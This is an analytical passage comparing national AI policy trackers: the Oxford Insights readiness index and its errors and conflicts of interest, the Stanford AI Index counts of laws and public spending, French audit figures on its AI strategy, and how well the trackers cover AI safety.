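| China | 6 | 8 |
| Canada | 11 | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 | 19 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Ukraine | 40 | 41 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 |
| Lebanon | 113 | 117 |

A footnote in the new report acknowledges the incorrect scores and ranks but does not explain the error. Lebanon's scores for policy capacity, governance and public sector adoption are the same in both versions, while its other three pillar scores changed. The inferred weights also reproduce its December total of 34.38, so the error was probably in the data for some of the pillars and not in the weighting. Lebanon's total fell by only 0.12 points, but it lost four places because scores elsewhere mostly rose, and the average went up in all nine regions.

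The corrected report still contains errors. Its text gives Australia 73.11 points, which would put it behind Canada in 12th place, but the table ranks it ninth. New Zealand is 38th in the text and 37th in the table. The text also says the Philippines rose seven places, which was true of its December rank but not its new one. These errors are probably left over from the first version. The table is the safer source, and anyone citing a 2025 rank should check which version it came from. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) still listed the country in 49th place on 2 January.

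### China's rise

China came 16th in 2023, 23rd in 2024 and eighth in 2025. Between the last two editions, Oxford Insights changed the question the index is meant to answer, the indicators and the weights. The report does not score both years by the same method, so readers cannot separate China's progress from the effect of the new method. The same problem affects every other change of rank since 2024, including Spain's rise from 31st to 13th.

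Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise in the ranking to growing evidence of its strength. In 2024 its output of AI research matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek have rivalled Western ones at a fraction of the development cost. They think China probably deserves a higher rank still, but the government discloses little about its initiatives, outsiders have limited data on where it uses AI, and much of the country's technology operates separately from Western platforms and standards.

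The pillar scores fit this explanation. China scores 49.02 on public sector adoption, below the world average of about 54, and more than 74 on every other pillar. If it matched South Korea's 79.23 on public sector adoption, its total would be 80.80, almost level with France in second place. But the low score could also be accurate, and secrecy can hide failures as well as successes. When Oxford Insights believes a country's rank is wrong, the rank is best read as a measure of what its researchers could observe.

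### Does the index measure readiness?

The economist Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared Oxford Insights' index with four others, including one on digital transformation in general. The average correlation between pairs of indexes was 0.47, where 1 would mean that scores rise together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Adding two more indexes lowered the average to 0.33. A technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), gives the same range. Some of the indexes measure research and start-ups while others measure public administration, so low agreement does not prove that any one of them is wrong.

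The readiness index agreed much better with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, at 0.93. This is some evidence that it measures something consistent, though possibly general development more than AI. Levy Yeyati also found that scores on both indexes rise with income. On the Oxford index, a country with twice the income per person of another scores about five points more on average. Latin American and Caribbean countries score about nine points less than others at the same income level. Levy Yeyati attributes this gap partly to indicators that miss informal businesses, services built for mobile phones and work published in Spanish or Portuguese, but accepts that the region lags. His figures need some caution because the notes to one chart give the number of countries outside the region as 306, far more than exist. The figures also come from the 2023 edition of the Oxford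 index, so they do not test the new method.

His more serious objection is that governments may "invest for the index". A strategy document is cheap to produce and easy for a researcher to find, while a working service for farmers may go unnoticed. Levy Yeyati cites anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to become more visible in indexes such as this one, even when they had negligible budgets to carry them out. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI set a target of being among the top 15 countries in AI. These examples show that governments care about rankings, but they don't show how much money or effort governments have diverted as a result.

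Iida and colleagues reply to part of this, saying that they kept a strong focus on positive outcomes and broadened their measures so that governments can earn credit for different approaches, such as voluntary rules instead of laws. The new weights also make documents count for less. The whole policy capacity pillar is now worth 10 points, barely more than the strategy indicator alone in 2023. Egypt and Serbia get full marks on it, as does the United Kingdom, but they rank only 52nd and 40th. The pillar can still change a country's rank in the upper part of the table, where scores are close. Switzerland scores just 39 for policy capacity and ranks 26th, and full marks would lift it to 14th.

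Other researchers have questioned the idea of readiness. Nzobonimpa and Savard (2023), in *Ready but irresponsible?*, looked for combinations of conditions that accompany a high score on the index, and found that even some advanced democracies were ready for AI without being correspondingly accountable for its use. The governance and resilience pillars address this concern, but together they make up only a quarter of the total score. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, examined the data behind global rankings and argued that they steer AI policy towards established ideas of economic competitiveness. The 2023 readiness index, for example, took several indicators from existing indexes of competitiveness and innovation.

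### Ranking governments and advising them

Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence for the 2026 edition. The submissions could help its researchers find policies they would otherwise miss, especially in languages they do not read. They could also favour governments with the staff to compile good evidence, much as diligent contact points raise a country's count in the OECD database.

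The firm also has a commercial interest in the governments it ranks. Its chief executive writes in the 2025 report that the firm has supported many of them in their work on AI. The report's six-member advisory council includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director at AI Singapore, that country's national programme. One of the report's authors led the firm's bid writing and partnerships in 2022, according to the profile published with Rahim (2022), in *Government AI Readiness 2021 Index*. An influential ranking can bring in clients, and a firm may be reluctant to give a client a low score.

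There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Mexico, whose 2018 strategy paper Oxford Insights helped write, came 68th in 2023 and 77th in 2025, with only 35 out of 100 for policy capacity. But one former client's results are weak evidence about the rest. The report does not list the firm's government clients, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether clients score better than similar countries.

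## Counting public spending, laws and safety measures: the Stanford AI Index and other sources

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index every year. Its policy chapter counts what governments have adopted, enacted, built or paid for, rather than scoring their readiness.

Most of the policy counts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* start from other organisations' data. The data on national strategies come from Oxford Insights, those on G20 countries' laws from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and those on state-backed supercomputers from the research group Epoch AI. Stanford's own team counts US state laws, federal regulations and witnesses at congressional hearings, and estimates public spending from government records.

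The map of national strategies is therefore not independent of the readiness index, so agreement between them is not separate confirmation that a country has a strategy. Any gaps that the readiness index inherits from the OECD database could also appear on Stanford's map. Stanford HAI says the map shows "policy intent rather than actual progress", because the data cover what governments have published, not what they have carried out. The map's colour key starts in 2019, so it does not show when early adopters such as Canada acted.

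The chapter's main finding on strategies is that emerging economies accounted for more than half of those adopted in 2024. This is partly because most rich countries already had a strategy by then. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Stanford HAI expects implementation and regulatory capacity to be the next difficulty, particularly in Africa.

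### Enacted laws

The 2026 edition counts only AI laws that G20 countries enacted from 2016 to 2025. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), searched for laws containing the term "artificial intelligence" in 116 countries and territories and found 204. The two sets of figures do not match, as these eight countries show.

| Country | 2025 edition (2016–2024) | 2026 edition (2016–2025) |
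|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Adding a year cannot lower a running total, so the falls must come from the change of method, which is mentioned in a footnote in the 2026 edition. A reader comparing the two editions could wrongly conclude that Russia had repealed most of its AI laws. Portugal and Belgium, which had 20 and 18 laws in the older count, are missing from the new one because they are not G20 members.

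The count of US state laws is more consistent across editions. California had 42 AI laws in the 2025 edition, enacted 20 more during 2025 and has 62 in the 2026 edition. Together the states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, six times the 25 listed in the G20 count for the United States over the whole decade.

These totals don't measure how strictly a country regulates AI. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and that a large bill with many AI provisions counts only once. South Korea's framework act on AI and the US Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, each count as one law. The 2025 edition counted a French law on access to cultural works because it lets a regulator use AI to detect piracy.

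The count of one law for China is probably the most misleading figure in the table, because Chinese regulators often act through administrative rules. For example, in March 2025 they completed rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. The chapter's timeline includes this measure, but it is not an act of the legislature. The country chart also has no bar for the European Union, although the EU's AI Act applies in Germany, France and Italy.

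### How Stanford measures public spending

Government spending goes through several stages between announcement and payment. A pledge is a sum a government announces. An award is the agreed or maximum value of a contract it signs, and an obligation is money it has legally bound itself to pay. The AI Index uses obligations for the United States and awards for Europe.

For the United States, Stanford's team collects federal contracts, grants and Other Transaction Agreements, which are flexible agreements that agencies use mostly for research and prototypes. Each award can involve many transactions over several years. The team starts counting when AI-related activity first appears in an award, and adjusts for early cancellations of obligated money.

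Suppose an agency signs a five-year software contract and obligates $2 million in each of the first two years. In the third year it adds AI work and begins obligating $3 million a year. The method would count $9 million of the $13 million total as AI spending. It excludes the first two years but counts all of the later money, even if AI is a small part of the work.

| US awards, 2013–2024 | Number | Total | Median |
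|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 22,364 | $15.9 billion | $304,000 |
| Contracts | 3,347 | $3.9 billion | $150,000 |
| Other Transaction Agreements | 185 | $0.65 billion | $1 million |

The total is about $20.4 billion, of which 84 per cent dates from 2021 or later. Most of it supports research. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation each provided roughly 40 per cent of the grant money. The Defense Department accounts for 73 per cent of the contracts and other agreements by value.

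For Europe, the team uses contract notices from the EU's procurement database and several British databases. It leaves out grants because comparable data are unavailable for most countries. Many notices are for framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for purchases that may follow. If a ministry signs a framework with a ceiling of €50 million and orders €5 million of services, the notice will typically show €50 million.

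The European total for 2013–2024 is about $3.7 billion. The United Kingdom accounts for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The UK's lead may partly reflect better records, since Stanford's team searched more databases for the UK than for EU members, although the team left out Northern Ireland. Spending also seems to be rising quickly. Germany awarded 40 per cent of its total in 2024, and the UK awarded 28 per cent.

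On these figures the United States has spent five and a half times as much as Europe, but most of that gap comes from the grants. Without them the American total is about $4.6 billion, not far above Europe's. Even this comparison is rough, because the American sums are obligations and many of the European ones are ceilings, so Stanford HAI presents the two regions separately. The chapter's web summary, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), gives both totals without explaining this difference.

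The missing European grants are substantial. According to the European Court of Auditors (2024), the European Commission pledged to raise EU-funded investment in AI research and innovation to €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, and to €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027. The auditors treat the €1.5 billion as a three-year total, whereas CIFAR's 2018 report listed it as an annual figure, a difference larger than many countries' entire AI budgets.

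Stanford HAI also compares $20.4 billion of American public spending over twelve years with $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025. A fairer comparison would use public spending in 2024 alone, about $5.9 billion, but that is only 2 per cent of the private figure, so public spending is still modest beside private investment.

### From pledge to payment: the French case

France pledged €1.5 billion (US$1.75 billion) for AI in March 2018, and the AI Index records $320 million in French contracts. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show how much of the pledge the government delivered. The pledge covered five years from 2018, and much of it was for research institutes, university chairs and doctoral students, which governments usually fund through grants. The contracts go back to 2013 and can include purchases by public bodies unrelated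 to the strategy. Some of the contract values are also upper limits.

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, compares the state's original spending plan for 2018–2022 with the sums it finally committed.

| Heading | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
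| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state committed 83 per cent of the planned amount, but the more serious change was in how the money was divided, which a single total, whether pledged or spent, would not show. Research received a third more than planned, support for the economy lost over two thirds of its budget, and the higher education programme did not happen.

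Even these figures are approximate. The auditors found that no government body had rigorously tracked the money, and that officials had great difficulty reconstructing it afterwards. Much of the funding came from existing general programmes, so officials had to decide how much of each to count as part of the AI strategy. The Cour des comptes could not establish a reliable figure for the private money that the government had also announced.

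The strategy's second phase fell further short. For 2023–2025 the state planned €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced, and by 30 June 2025 it had used only 35 per cent of that. The auditors blame the slow start of most programmes. Some of the remaining money may still be spent, so the 35 per cent is stronger evidence of a delay than of a failure to spend what was planned.

To compare a pledge with payments, a government would need to list the programmes the pledge covers and report how much money was announced, budgeted, legally committed and paid for each. It would also have to separate new money from reallocated money, and public money from private. In 2023 France's audit office, the Cour des comptes, recommended a single budget document for AI policy, but the French government has only partly acted on the recommendation. The auditors struggled to trace the money even with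 access to the ministries, so an outside tracker is unlikely to manage it from procurement notices.

### Larger announcements

The pledges of 2018 look small beside recent ones. The Stanford HAI edition of 2025 lists these among its examples of government investment in AI infrastructure:

| Country | Announced sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| France | €109 billion | AI infrastructure |
| Saudi Arabia | $100 billion | Project Transcendence, to build a technology hub |
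| China | $47.5 billion | a fund for semiconductor production |
| Canada | C$2.4 billion | computing, start-ups, adoption and a safety institute |
| India | $1.25 billion | computing, data and domestic AI models |

These sums are announcements, and not all of the money comes from governments. The French sum is about a hundred times what the state planned to spend on its AI strategy in 2023–2025, so nearly all of it must come from other investors. China's fund supports chips in general, including many unrelated to AI. The edition's list of highlights also gives the Canadian sum in dollars without specifying Canadian dollars, which makes it look about a third larger than it is if read as US dollars.

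Governments can also withdraw a pledge. In August 2024 the new British government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. A tracker that recorded only announcements would still include that money. Physical results are sometimes easier to check. The target of India's programme was 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and Iida and colleagues report that it had acquired 38,000 by the end of 2025.

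### Safety coverage across the trackers

Safety coverage here means how far a strategy or tracker addresses the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, for example through testing, risk assessment or a safety institute. General ethical principles do not count on their own. Most trackers cover safety somewhere, but seldom as a separate subject.

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also compares countries, scoring 40 of them on 43 indicators grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars. The pillars cover AI development, the conditions for governing AI, governance instruments such as strategies and laws, and the effectiveness of governance.

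| Tracker | Closest category or indicator to safety |
|---|---|
| Dutton's overview and CIFAR reports | ethics; no safety heading |
| OECD.AI database | the OECD Principle on robustness, security and safety |
| Government AI Readiness Index | part of the resilience pillar |
| AI Index policy chapter, 2025 | safety institutes, as a chapter highlight |
| AI Index policy chapter, 2026 | no section on safety institutes or model testing |
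| AGILE Index 2025 | summits, publications, impact assessment and incidents |

The OECD label can help users find relevant policies, but it does not show whether a policy requires testing. Safety is one part of the readiness index's resilience pillar, so a government could score well on that pillar for its employment or energy policies while doing little about dangerous systems.

The AI Index gave safety institutes more attention in 2025 than in 2026. The 2025 edition recorded the first two, in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2023, and the pledges made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to create more. It also covered the launch of an international network in November 2024, with more than $11 million for research. The 2026 policy chapter has a new section on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own AI, but none on the institutes. Its timeline still includes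 important safety measures, such as California's law requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols. In the count of legislation, however, that law is just one of the 20 AI-related laws California passed in 2025. The spending figures don't show safety separately either, because they divide money by agency or sector.

The AGILE Index has four yes-or-no indicators for national strategies: whether a country has one, and whether it includes an implementation plan, covers training and discusses ethics. A yes earns 100 points and a no earns zero. None of the four covers safety. All 40 countries get full marks on the first, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Some of those marks are open to question. For example, Zeng and colleagues credit South Africa with a strategy as of March 2025, while the 2026 AI Index lists South Africa's as still in development.

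Other parts of the AGILE Index cover safety. One indicator measures participation in nine international agreements and meetings, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and the first meeting of the network of safety institutes. Another counts research publications on safety and security. Others cover impact assessments and the number of recorded AI incidents, which roughly doubled in 2024. These are reasonable signs of interest in safety, but a government could score well on most of them without testing any models.

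The overall ranking also warrants some caution. Research institutes in Beijing produce the AGILE Index with Chinese public funding, and its 2025 edition moves China from second place to first, ahead of the United States. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on safe AI. The policy did change, and the index publishes its scoring rules, but it ranks China far higher than Oxford Insights, which places it eighth.

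None of these trackers shows how many of the world's strategies deal seriously with severe harm, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have examined a large sample of strategies to find out. The closest work addresses other questions. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compared goals with policy instruments and found that ethical aims often lacked matching regulation, but the finding is hard to check because the paper gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies.

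The most specific figures cover sub-Saharan Africa, where 29 countries have a strategy in place or under development. Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries commit to monitoring risks in their strategies, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. This suggests that many governments have accepted the aim of managing AI risks without yet deciding how. Fourteen countries have ethical principles under development, and only Namibia has published ethics guidelines. The report has no matching counts for other regions, so it cannot show whether sub-Saharan Africa is unusual.

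Kenya is the only country in the region that belongs to the international network of safety institutes. The network began with ten members, and most countries in every region were outside it, so the absence of Kenya's neighbours is limited evidence that they neglect safety. Kenya ranks 18th in the world on the resilience pillar, compared with 68th overall.
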